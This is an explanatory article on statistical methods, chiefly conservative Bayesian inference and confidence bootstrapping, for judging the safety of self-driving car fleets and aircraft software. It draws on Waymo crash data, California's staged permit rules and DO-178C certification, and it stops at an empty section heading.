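The method is more practical where the requirement is less strict. Zhao and colleagues mention farm and industrial vehicles that operate in restricted areas. By their formula, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence in a failure rate of one in 10,000 miles needs about 830 failure-free miles to support a claim of one in 1,000, compared with about 3,000 in the classical calculation.

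### Where the prior confidence could come from

Being 90% sure that a car is 100 times as safe as a human driver, before it has driven on public roads, is a very strong belief. Engineers normally support such beliefs by checking that a design follows from its requirements. This is hard when much of the car's behaviour comes from machine learning, because the developers did not derive that behaviour from written requirements.

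Zhao and colleagues focus instead on the parts of the car that guard against failures in the machine-learned parts. A safety subsystem that only has to bring the car to a safe stop can be fairly simple and need not use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. If this subsystem is enough to prevent accidents, confidence that it has no faults is also confidence that the whole car is safe. As with the nuclear software, the initial confidence would come from the record of similar subsystems verified in the same way, and simulated driving without failures could raise it.

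The condition that the subsystem can prevent accidents is hard to meet. Stopping does not help if the car notices a pedestrian too late, or if stopping is itself dangerous. The subsystem's success rate also depends on the situations the learned part puts it in, which can change when the developers retrain the car.

A track record of whole cars would avoid that problem, but nobody has one at the required level. Showing by driving alone that one earlier model was 100 times as safe as a human driver would take about 27 billion miles without a death, and 90% confidence in the next model would require eight earlier models that had all passed this test. The track record therefore has to be of subsystems, whose faults engineers can find by means other than driving.

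Simulation can provide direct evidence about fatal crashes. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software does not repeat common human mistakes, but much less evidence about mistakes that only a machine would make, since people had started every crash in the sample. The 18% it failed to avoid in the second role also suggests that a hundredfold reduction in all fatal crashes would be very hard to reach while humans drive most of the other cars.

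*Disengagements*, in which a human safety driver takes over from the car during testing, happen often enough to analyse. Zhao and colleagues applied reliability growth models to 528 of them from 51 months of Waymo's testing, and the better-performing models predicted a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether the car is safe. A nervous safety driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and an inattentive one may miss a danger that happens to end harmlessly. As the car improves, the safety driver may trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements can fall faster than the danger. The trend also does not guarantee that the latest software is better than the previous version.

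A growth model could still supply the prior for CBI if it made predictions about hazardous situations and its high-confidence predictions had generally proved right. Researchers have rarely checked the models at such high levels of confidence. In 2019 Zhao and colleagues called justifying strong enough priors "an unsolved problem", and their 2020 paper left it for further investigation. The figure of 69 million miles therefore shows how much a justified prior would help, but no one has yet shown how to justify one.

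### What happens after a death

One failure in testing would probably end the assessment of a nuclear protection system, but a car company may argue that a single death was bad luck, keep the design, and ask to continue driving. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles the cars would then have to drive to restore the original safety claim.

Their prior also requires the assessor to state a lower limit, $q_{\min}$, below which $q$ cannot fall for any car. Without it, the worst-case prior could put the whole 90% at values of $q$ arbitrarily close to zero, and a single death would reduce the guarantee to zero, as a failure did in the nuclear example. Zhao and colleagues set the limit at $10^{-15}$ per mile, because a tyre or engine can fail catastrophically on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

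For a record with one or more deaths, the worst-case prior in this example moves the 90% from $\varepsilon$ down to $q_{\min}$, the value that makes those deaths hardest to explain. With $k$ deaths in the record, the total number of miles required becomes

$$n \approx \frac{k\,\ln(b/q_{\min}) + \ln\dfrac{C(1-a)}{(1-C)\,a}}{b-q_{\min}}$$

One death adds $\ln(b/q_{\min})$, about 16.2, to the 0.747 from before, which raises the required distance from 69 million miles to 1.56 billion. A company that had a death just after completing its 69 million miles would have to drive almost 1.5 billion more without another death.

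This depends on the lower limit $q_{\min}$, which is nearly impossible to measure. Dividing $q_{\min}$ by ten adds about 211 million miles to the requirement. If $q_{\min}$ were $10^{-12}$ instead of $10^{-15}$, the total would be about 920 million miles.

The lower limit also depends on what counts as a mishap. If the assessor counts only deaths that the car itself causes, tyre and engine failures may be the only unavoidable causes. If every fatal crash involving the car counts, the lower limit should be much higher than $10^{-15}$, because even perfect software could not always prevent a drunk driver from hitting the car at a red light. The target also has to change in that case. If other drivers cause deaths in crashes with the car at just 1% of the human fatality rate, those deaths alone account for the entire rate allowed for a car that is meant to be 100 times as safe.

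Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car's fatality rate is at most half the human rate, and argues that other road users make anything below a tenth of the human rate impossible. These figures are only illustrative. The table compares the miles needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

| Deaths in the record | Classical calculation | CBI, target 1/100 of the human rate, lower limit $10^{-15}$ | CBI, target 1/2 of the human rate, lower limit 1/10 of it |
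|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 69 million | 137 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.56 billion | 311 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 3.04 billion | 546 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 4.53 billion | 780 million |

The more ambitious prior does better only if there are no deaths. After one death, it requires more than three times as many miles as the classical calculation, while the modest prior still requires fewer. The modest prior allows for an occasional death in a good car, so a death counts less against the car. But its lower limit is also a strong assumption, because the theorem treats it as certain.

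With more deaths, the original prior leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a company has recorded 43 deaths and wants to claim a rate 20% below that of human drivers. A uniform prior requires 6.4 billion miles and CBI requires 79 billion. A fleet at the claimed rate would cause nearly 690 deaths in 79 billion miles, so only 43 would look like overwhelming evidence that the fleet was safer than claimed. The worst-case prior produces only 95% confidence because it assigns every good car a rate of $10^{-15}$ deaths per mile, which would make even one death in that distance very unlikely.

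Zhao and colleagues argue that the difference serves public safety because their method does not add hidden optimism. That is a fair defence of the calculation but not of the prior. Hardly anyone believes that a car which meets its target must have a fatality rate of $10^{-15}$, and an assessor with grounds to think otherwise should include that view in the prior. Salako and Muhammad's later method allows this by using several intervals below the target.

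A longer clean record supports a stricter bound, but after a death the company usually needs more extra miles to restore a stricter bound than a looser one. The extra distance levels off as the clean record before the death grows without limit, approaching $1/\varepsilon$, or about 9.2 billion miles for the hundredfold target, whatever the assessor's prior confidence was.

### The record of the largest driverless fleet

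Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost the distance in the RAND calculation, which Kalra and Paddock judged impossible to cover before release. Waymo covered most of it after release, while carrying passengers, so those miles could not have been the reason for releasing the cars.

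The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts follow from the reductions Waymo publishes.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. If another driver hits a Waymo car in traffic, even one that is standing still, and someone dies, the crash counts as "serious injury or worse" and in every other category whose conditions it meets. The person who died may have been in the Waymo car, in another vehicle or on foot. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because the police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too.

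Waymo does not publish a separate result for fatal crashes because, it says, the mileage is still too small for a statistically significant comparison. The record contains three crashes in the most serious category, so at most three were fatal, unless there were others for which Waymo could not obtain a police report.

The confidence these miles support therefore depends on how many of the three crashes were fatal. If none was, the record is about 3.5 million miles short of the classical requirement, but CBI with the hundredfold target would already guarantee 99.4% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If one was fatal, the same prior would guarantee only about 0.002%. The more modest prior is less sensitive, guaranteeing 97% confidence with no fatal crashes, 93% with one, 56% with two and 11% with three. An argument is a poor basis for a licensing decision if a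 drunk driver hitting a stationary car can reduce its confidence from near-certainty to almost nothing, so the assessor needs to define the mishap and set the lower limit before seeing the record.

Even these figures are only a rough guide. The RAND benchmark is the number of people killed per mile on all US roads, including motorways. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes and compares them with human-driven vehicles on surface streets. A crash involves about 1.8 vehicles on average, so a rate per vehicle is higher than a rate per crash. Human crash rates also differ so much between places that Waymo advises against using a national average.

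For less severe crashes, the evidence is strong enough without any prior. Waymo has had three crashes with serious injury or death, which puts the classical 95% upper limit on the expected number at about 7.8. Human drivers would be expected to have 58. If that benchmark is right, Waymo's true rate is very probably less than a seventh of the human one. For crashes with injuries of any kind, Waymo has had 183 and human drivers would be expected to have 1,024, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain.

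Serious doubts about these results concern the comparison with human drivers. Police never hear about many human crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate using a national estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. That estimate may not fit each city. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. None of the five areas has much snow. The record also combines many software versions, as if the crash rate had stayed the same throughout.

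Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million driverless miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Based on that analysis, Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. With almost five times the mileage, the reductions are now 93%, 86% and 96%, so the early results were not due to luck.

An independent study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 such crashes by driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers,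 a reduction of 68%. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

Both sets of data suggest that much of the remaining risk comes from other drivers. *Rise of the machines*, the research paper behind the IIHS figures, found that driverless vehicles were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. In Waymo's larger record, rear-end collisions account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes and are only 48% below the human benchmark.

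In the record, serious-injury crashes are about 95% rarer for Waymo than for human drivers, and fatal crashes would be too if deaths made up the same share of serious crashes for both. But that share may differ because Waymo's mix of crashes is different, with fewer at intersections and proportionally more in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. Waymo's three serious crashes are far too few to measure the share.

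## Expanding a vehicle fleet step by step

With confidence bootstrapping, a company that wants to add ten self-driving cars next month only has to show that the enlarged fleet will probably operate for that month without a mishap, not that the cars are as safe as human drivers. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a 90% probability that a fleet's self-driving functions will cause no accident over the next year, a figure that an insurer could also use to set a premium.

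This smaller claim needs much less driving. An assessor who is 90% sure that a car is 100 times as safe as a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it at least matches human drivers. After only one million such miles, the same assessor can be at least 94% confident that the next five million will also pass without a death. Average human drivers would have about a 95% chance of covering that distance without one. The assessor can therefore show that the risk over the next five million miles is at most roughly the human level, long before anyone can show that the car's failure rate is that low.

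### The confidence horizon

The *confidence horizon* is the amount of future operation that can be expected, with the required confidence, to be free of mishaps. If the assessor states only a probability $P_0$ that the system is fault-free, then after $n$ miles, trips or vehicle-months without a mishap, the horizon is another $kn$, where $k$ is the extension factor.

The formula for nuclear protection software gives the guaranteed confidence $C$ for any $P_0$ and $k$. A fleet manager usually starts from the other end, with a required confidence, and asks how strong the prior belief has to be. Rearranging the formula gives

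$$\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} = \frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\left(\frac{C}{k+1}\right)^{1/k}$$

The left side is the prior odds that the system has no faults. For $C = 0.95$, the first term on the right is 19, the odds the manager wants that a stretch will pass without a mishap. With $k = 5$, the other two terms are 0.83 and 0.69. Multiplying the three gives prior odds of about 11 to 1, or a $P_0$ of 0.92.

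Bishop and colleagues calculated the $P_0$ needed for a range of horizons:

| Future operation as a multiple of the past ($k$) | $P_0$ for 90% confidence | $P_0$ for 95% confidence | $P_0$ for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

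For short future stretches, a sceptic can rely mostly on the operating record. Someone who gives the system only even odds of having no faults can still be 95% confident that it will run without failure for a fifth as long as it already has. For long stretches, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior.

The lower rows also show how sensitive the horizon is to $P_0$. At 95% confidence, raising $P_0$ from 0.92 to 0.95 extends the horizon from five times the past record to a hundred times or more. Few people could defend a difference of three percentage points in such a judgement, so a cautious manager would use a low $P_0$ and accept a short horizon.

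The formula gives no horizon for the first step, because there is no record to multiply. With a $P_0$ of 0.92, the guarantee for the first day is only 92%, less than the 95% the manager requires later, because the worst case is a system that fails immediately. Bishop and colleagues mention two real examples, the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was certain to destroy it, and early Space Shuttle software, which had a one in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight.

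A long series of steps, each with a 5% risk, need not lead to a mishap, because a fault-free system gets through every step. If 0.92 is a sound value for $P_0$, the chance of a mishap at any point in the programme, judged before it starts, is at most 8%, however many steps there are.

### What fleet growth does to the horizon

If the fleet stays the same size and works at a steady rate, the horizon in calendar time is also $k$ times the time elapsed. With $k = 5$, two months without a mishap support operating for the remaining ten months of a one-year pilot. Five years without a mishap support operating a fixed group of mining trucks for the remaining 25 years of their 30-year design life.

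A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. Suppose that a factory delivers $r$ vehicles a month, and that each starts work at once and drives the same distance every month. After $t$ months there are $rt$ vehicles, and the average number over the whole period is half that. The record therefore amounts to

$$n = \frac{rt^2}{2}$$

vehicle-months, one vehicle-month being one vehicle operating for one month. Past and future operation together may reach $(k+1)n$. If the fleet takes another $h$ months to reach that total, it will have been growing for $t+h$ months by then, so

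$$\frac{r(t+h)^2}{2} = (k+1)\,\frac{rt^2}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h = \left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t$$

For $k = 5$, $h$ is about $1.45t$, so a year of steady growth without a mishap supports almost another year and a half. For $k = 3$, the horizon equals the time elapsed. The production rate $r$ cancels out, so a factory making ten vehicles a month has the same horizon in calendar time as one making a thousand.

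The fleet can even grow exponentially without any loss of confidence. In Strigini's slides, one vehicle runs for a year without a mishap, which supports five more vehicle-years. If those also pass without a mishap, the record of six vehicle-years supports 30 more. But the supported period then stops getting longer in calendar time. With $k = 5$, past and future operation together are six times the past. A fleet that doubles every year multiplies its total operation by six in about 2.6 years, so its record never supports operation further ahead than that, however long the fleet runs without a mishap.

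A sudden increase in production shortens the horizon immediately. After five years of steady production with $k = 5$, the horizon is 7.2 years. If the company then opens an identical second production line, the horizon drops to 5.8 years. If it quadruples production instead, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and takes about three years to recover. When the company plans the increase, the horizon starts to shrink before the new line opens, because the future operation already includes the extra vehicles. Much later, as old vehicles retire and the fleet stops growing, the horizon rises from 1.45 times the elapsed time back towards five times.

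### A fleet on a restricted site

Confidence bootstrapping works best for vehicles that do a limited job in a controlled place, such as trucks in an open-pit mine. Their safety may depend on a subsystem that only has to detect a fixed obstacle with lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) and brake if the vehicle approaches too fast. A high $P_0$ is plausible for such a simple subsystem, although the engineers may still have misunderstood a hazard.

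Bishop and colleagues describe a hypothetical fleet of this kind, with a $P_0$ of 0.92 and a required confidence of 95%, so that $k = 5$. Five vehicles operate for 24 months, and then ten new ones enter service every month. By month 24 the five vehicles have accumulated 120 vehicle-months without a mishap, which support 600 more. The original five alone would take ten years to use those up, but with the new vehicles the fleet operates for $5h + 5h^2$ vehicle-months in the next $h$ months, which reaches 600 after about ten and a half months. This horizon falls to about ten months shortly after month 24, then starts to grow again.

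If the managers think ten months is too short, they can add three vehicles a month from month 24 and ten a month from month 36. The horizon then never drops below 15.4 months. It is shortest around month 30, when the company is still adding only three vehicles a month but the horizon already extends into the period of faster growth. This plan gives the managers about five more months of foresight, but leaves the company with 41 vehicles at month 36 instead of 125.

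The managers can also start from the horizon they want and work out how fast the fleet may grow. In this example, if they added about seven vehicles a month, the shortest horizon would be about a year. Under the original plan, production lasts 16 years and each vehicle operates for 25 years. By about year 13, the fleet will have completed a sixth of its total lifetime operation. If it has had no mishap by then, the horizon covers the rest of its life.

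### Test cars on public roads

For cars in ordinary traffic, Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be very confident that $q$ is exactly zero. Their second example replaces $P_0$ with 80% confidence that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, which is near the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers. The evidence might include verification of the safety monitors, laboratory tests of the machine-learned parts, simulated driving and trials on closed circuits.

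Over a short enough distance, such a low rate makes practically no difference. If each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, 100 vehicle-months come to a million kilometres. A car with exactly this rate would have a 1% chance of an accident over that distance, which is small compared with the 10% risk the decision maker accepts in this example. The table for $P_0$ is therefore a fair approximation, and it gives $k = 3$ for 80% prior confidence and 90% required confidence.

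| Month | Test cars | Mishap-free record at the end of the month, in vehicle-months | Further operation it supports, in vehicle-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, the 39 vehicle-months last 4.3 months. The paper gives the accepted probability of a mishap in this example as "at most 90%", but this should be "at most 10%".

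The result is a weak guarantee if the mishap is a fatal accident. Average human drivers would have only about a 0.3% chance of causing a death over 39 vehicle-months, or 390,000 kilometres. A guarantee that allows a risk of up to 10% shows that the test cars are unlikely to be a disaster, but not that they are as safe as other traffic.

The guarantee is more useful if a mishap means any reported injury, because human drivers would have about a 17% chance of at least one over the same 390,000 kilometres, well above the 10% limit. But the assessor would need 80% prior confidence in an injury rate of one per 100 million kilometres, which is almost 50 times lower than the human rate. This would be very hard to justify unless the assessor counts only injuries that the car causes.

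### Where the argument stops working

If the assessor has stated only $P_0$, a single mishap reduces the guarantee to zero, as it does for a nuclear protection system. This is reasonable early in a rollout. A car that meets a target of one serious accident per 100 million kilometres has only a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in its first 100,000 kilometres, so an accident that early is a strong warning.

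The same response makes less sense later. After ten million kilometres, even a car that exactly meets the target has a 10% chance of having had an accident, and after 70 million the chance is 50%. An accident at that stage may be bad luck, or the car may be ten times as dangerous as it should be. A car that dangerous would still have had a 37% chance of driving the first ten million kilometres without an accident. Bishop and colleagues admit that their method cannot tell these cases apart. Once a fleet has had many accidents, ordinary statistics can estimate the rate, so the problem lies in the middle of the rollout, when there have been only a few. Salako and Muhammad's later method, which uses several intervals, could help at that stage.

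Replacing $P_0$ with a small non-zero bound also limits how far the horizon can extend. A car with exactly one accident per 100 million kilometres has a 90% chance of driving about 10.5 million kilometres without one, so no mishap-free record can extend a 90% horizon beyond that distance. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. If each drove 10,000 kilometres a month, the fleet would cover 10.5 million kilometres in about a week.

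Bishop and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could justify lowering the bound, and so extending the horizon, by continuing to simulate and verify the car while the fleet operates. How much these activities could lower the bound is an open question.

The calculation also treats every vehicle-month as interchangeable, which is true only if future vehicles face the same mix of conditions as past ones. A single test car cannot sample all the regions where a large fleet will drive, and a summer of driving is poor evidence about winter. Adding cars on the same streets fits this assumption much better than sending them to a new city. Even on the same streets, a large fleet changes the traffic its own cars meet. Frequent software updates raise a similar problem because the driving record then comes partly from an earlier version of the car.

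Confidence in no mishap may not be what the decision maker needs either. It suits a public authority that wants to authorise only harmless operation, or a manufacturer that fears one early accident would drive away its customers. A company that expects to pay compensation after each accident needs to know how many accidents there will be. Strigini adds that small steps limit the risk to the public, but the vendor can still be badly wrong and have to ground or recall the whole fleet.

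### Near misses and positive trust balance

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) addresses the same problem without a formula. Developers can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety only by deploying it on a large scale, but that uncertainty makes deployment hard to justify. A common criterion for deployment is a *positive risk balance*, meaning that the car is safer than a human driver. Koopman and Wagner doubt that anyone can show this with high confidence before deployment.

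They illustrate the difficulty with a developer who uses 100 million miles of recorded road data to simulate ten billion miles, then checks the results with ten million miles of test driving. A kind of event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the road data. There may be many such kinds of event, so a deployed fleet could meet one of them fairly often. Simulations based on the road data would also miss any kind of event that is absent from it.

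Under a *positive trust balance*, the developer may deploy the car when the evidence supports a reasonable expectation that it is safe enough, even though considerable uncertainty remains. The developer must have validated the car as far as practicable and followed established engineering standards, and must monitor it closely after deployment and fix any problems. Koopman and Wagner also require a strong safety culture, partly because a company could misuse the approach by setting low initial standards and promising that later updates will fix the bugs.

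For the monitoring they recommend *safety performance indicators*, which come from ANSI/UL 4600, a 2020 American safety standard for autonomous products. These are operational measurements, including near misses as well as crashes, tied to the *safety case*, the structured argument that the car is safe enough for its intended use. Under the standard, developers update the safety case as operating data arrive. Since near misses are usually much more common than crashes, a developer who investigates each one can find and correct a dangerous fault before it kills anyone.

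Confidence bootstrapping does not use this information. If a fleet has no crashes but more near misses every month, its calculated horizon keeps growing, while a developer following Koopman and Wagner would already be looking for the cause. An assessor could count near misses as mishaps, but would then need prior confidence that the car has practically no near misses. The first one would reduce the guarantee to zero.

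However, a company can't calculate from a positive trust balance how many cars it may add next month. No one has established how near misses translate into a crash rate either, which Bishop and colleagues describe as a major concern. A company can combine the two approaches by using the confidence horizon as an upper limit on growth and near misses as a reason to grow more slowly.

A long horizon and a low average crash rate don't show who bears the risk, since a fleet could have both and still endanger mainly pedestrians when a mishap happens. Koopman and Widen argue that the industry should not rely on net risk alone. In their view, an acceptably safe car must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and its computer driver must not behave negligently.

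### Staged permits in California

California already requires companies to expand in steps. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles summarises the rules it adopted in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer first tests its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to operate commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Robotaxi companies also need approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged.

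California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to apply again if it wants to drive in new areas, on new types of road, at different hours, or more than 15 miles per hour faster. Most light vehicles then need at least 25,000 more test miles and heavy ones 250,000, and the company must submit an updated safety case. The test miles must cover all the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate. This partly addresses the problem that a small fleet may not encounter the conditions that a large one will.

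The required mileage does not depend on how much the company plans to drive afterwards. With $k = 5$, 50,000 miles without a mishap would support 250,000 more, which a fleet driving a million miles a week would complete in less than two days. The mileage is also too small to show much about safety by itself. A human driver has about a 96% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a reported injury, and a car ten times as dangerous would still have a 68% chance. The company therefore has to justify the permit mainly with its safety case and the operating data submitted with it.

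A company with a DMV permit for an area can enlarge its fleet there without a new application, because the DMV's list of changes that require one does not include an increase in the number of vehicles. Confidence bootstrapping would limit this kind of growth. Herger reports that Waymo plans to increase its fleet fivefold, which would use up any given horizon five times as fast.

The DMV can reduce a company's fleet, area or operating hours, require test drivers in the cars again, or suspend the permit. Its grounds for doing so include an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death, and its grounds for acting immediately include an "imminent hazard". The sections on restriction and suspension don't specify a number or rate of crashes that would trigger either. Their most definite trigger is a federal recall of the automated driving system, which allows the DMV to suspend the affected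 vehicles immediately. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data describing how it has corrected the problem.

Both regulators approved Waymo's latest expansion in the state. *Waymo announces huge expansion across Bay Area, but when will it start?* (Mass Transit) reports that the DMV published a map of the enlarged operating area in November 2025. Waymo asked the Public Utilities Commission in January 2026 to approve its passenger safety plan for that area, and received approval in August. *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo may now expand across 18 counties and more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco.

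Waymo does not intend to use the whole area at once. Its spokesperson Sandy Karp told the newspaper that expansion would be "gradual and guided by its safety framework". The company planned to offer driverless rides first in San Diego while it continued to validate its technology in Sacramento. Scott Moura of the University of California expected the pace in the Bay Area to depend on performance instead of a fixed timetable. Neither gave a figure for the performance needed to take the next step or the number of crashes that would stop it.

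A rule based on the simplest form of confidence bootstrapping would stop the fleet from growing after the first mishap. If any crash with a serious injury counted as a mishap, regardless of fault, Waymo would already have had to stop expanding, even though it has had far fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had. A workable rule for a fleet this large would have to limit the number of serious crashes over a given distance, and the company and its regulators would have to agree on the limit before the next expansion.

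## Aircraft software certified without a measured failure rate

For decades, regulators have approved software that helps fly airliners without asking its makers to show how often it fails. The rules do limit how often an aircraft's systems may fail. A *catastrophic* failure, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be so unlikely that nobody expects it "during the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type". For software, however, regulators accept evidence of how carefully the developers built and checked it. Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International have used CBI to explain why this may be rational.

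### One failure in a billion hours

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) derives a failure rate from the wording. The aircraft of one modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. To complete those flights without a catastrophic failure, the type needs a catastrophic failure rate no higher than about one in a billion hours.

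The number is only a rough translation of the rule, and regulators describe it in their guidance as an aid to engineering judgement. An aircraft type that makes 100 million flights averaging 1.5 hours each flies for 150 million hours. If its catastrophic failure rate were exactly one in a billion hours, it would have a 14% chance of at least one such failure in that time. With a billion flights, the chance would be 78%.

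Engineers can use the records of similar parts to estimate how often hardware wears out. Bishop and colleagues explain that Western aviation regulators require no statistical argument for design faults, including software bugs. Developers only have to show that they followed good practice, usually by complying with DO-178C, a guidance document that American and European industry bodies wrote jointly.

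DO-178C assigns software to a level according to the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects. Rushby and colleagues count 71 objectives for level A, 69 for level B, 62 for level C and 26 for level D. For example, developers must write high-level and low-level requirements at levels A to C, but only high-level ones at level D. At level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

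None of these objectives requires measuring a failure rate, and the differences between the levels do not correspond to differences in failure rate either. The guidance lets failures one severity category below catastrophic occur a hundred times as often as catastrophic ones, yet level A adds only two objectives and some independent checks to level B. This extra work seems unlikely to make software fail a hundred times less often. Rushby and colleagues suggest that it instead makes the assessor more confident that the software has no fault that could cause such a failure.

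### How belief in fault-freeness could justify certification

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, first try to reach the required rate directly. With $P_0$ now referring only to faults that could cause a catastrophic failure, and $q$ to the pfd of faulty software, the chance of a failure on a given demand is

$$q\,(1-P_0)$$

Aviation regulators seem to assume that faulty software is certain to fail, which makes $q$ equal to 1. To give one failure in a billion hours, $P_0$ would then have to be at least 0.999999999, which Bloomfield and Rushby call completely implausible. They see no credible values of $P_0$ and $q$ that would give that rate.

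They therefore go back to the wording of the rule, which concerns the whole life of the type. The chance of getting through $n$ demands without a failure is

$$P_0 + (1-P_0)(1-q)^n$$

The chance that an aircraft type never has a catastrophic software failure is at least $P_0$, however long it flies, so a $P_0$ of 0.9 makes it at least 90%. A type that flew 150 million hours over its whole life at exactly the official rate of one failure per billion hours would have only an 86% chance. Over a life of that length, a $P_0$ of 0.9 is therefore slightly better than meeting the official rate.

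But if regulators certify ten types with a $P_0$ of 0.9 each, they should expect one of them to have a critical fault. They need some assurance that a faulty type will not fail soon, and Bloomfield and Rushby use testing to provide it. They cite Strigini and Povyakalo's result that a $P_0$ above 0.9 gives a chance of survival "well above" 90% if the test covers more than a tenth of all past and future operation. For a $P_0$ of exactly 0.9 and a test of exactly a tenth, Strigini and Povyakalo's formula gives a chance of at least 92.9%, so the test adds only about three percentage points.

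Flight tests before certification may total only about 1,000 flights, far fewer than a tenth of those a type makes in its lifetime. With confidence bootstrapping, regulators can certify a new type if they have confidence in just its first few months, when few aircraft are flying. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that with 95% prior confidence, about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to begin. By the same formula, this guarantees 96.4% confidence in the next 100,000 hours.

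### A new airliner, step by step

Suppose a new airliner's software completes 10,000 hours of realistic testing without a critical failure. The manufacturer then delivers 100 aircraft a year at a steady rate, and each flies 3,000 hours a year. The fleet flies 150,000 hours in its first year and, if no aircraft retires, reaches 150 million hours after about 32 years. The table shows the $P_0$ an assessor needs before the tests to be 95% or 99% confident after them that the fleet will get through each period without a catastrophic software failure.

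| Period | Failure-free hours before it | Hours flown in it | $P_0$ for 95% | $P_0$ for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 10,000 | 150 million | 0.950 | 0.990 |
| First year | 10,000 | 150,000 | 0.937 | 0.987 |
| First six months | 10,000 | 37,500 | 0.907 | 0.981 |
| Second year | 160,000 | 450,000 | 0.895 | 0.978 |
| Sixth year | 3.76 million | 1.65 million | 0.692 | 0.928 |
| Eleventh year | 15.0 million | 3.15 million | 0.510 | 0.868 |

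If an assessor approves the whole life at once, the tests add almost nothing to the guarantee, less than a hundredth of a percentage point when $P_0$ is 0.9. Approval in steps requires less prior confidence. By the eleventh year, even an assessor who began with roughly even odds that the software was fault-free could be 95% confident that the next year would pass without a failure.

But the fleet has to get through the early steps first. An assessor who starts with even odds could never approve the first six months, so the programme needs a $P_0$ of about 0.91, which is not much lower than the 0.95 needed to approve the whole life at once.

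The stepwise argument also permits far more risk in early service than the official limit does. A 1% risk of a catastrophic failure in the first six months, or 37,500 hours, is equivalent to one failure in 3.75 million hours, about 270 times the official limit. At that limit of one failure in a billion hours, the risk over the same six months would be 0.004%. To guarantee a risk that low after the same tests, the assessor would need a $P_0$ of about 0.9999. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument can therefore match the official limit over an aircraft type's whole life, but not in its early service.

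### What the service record shows

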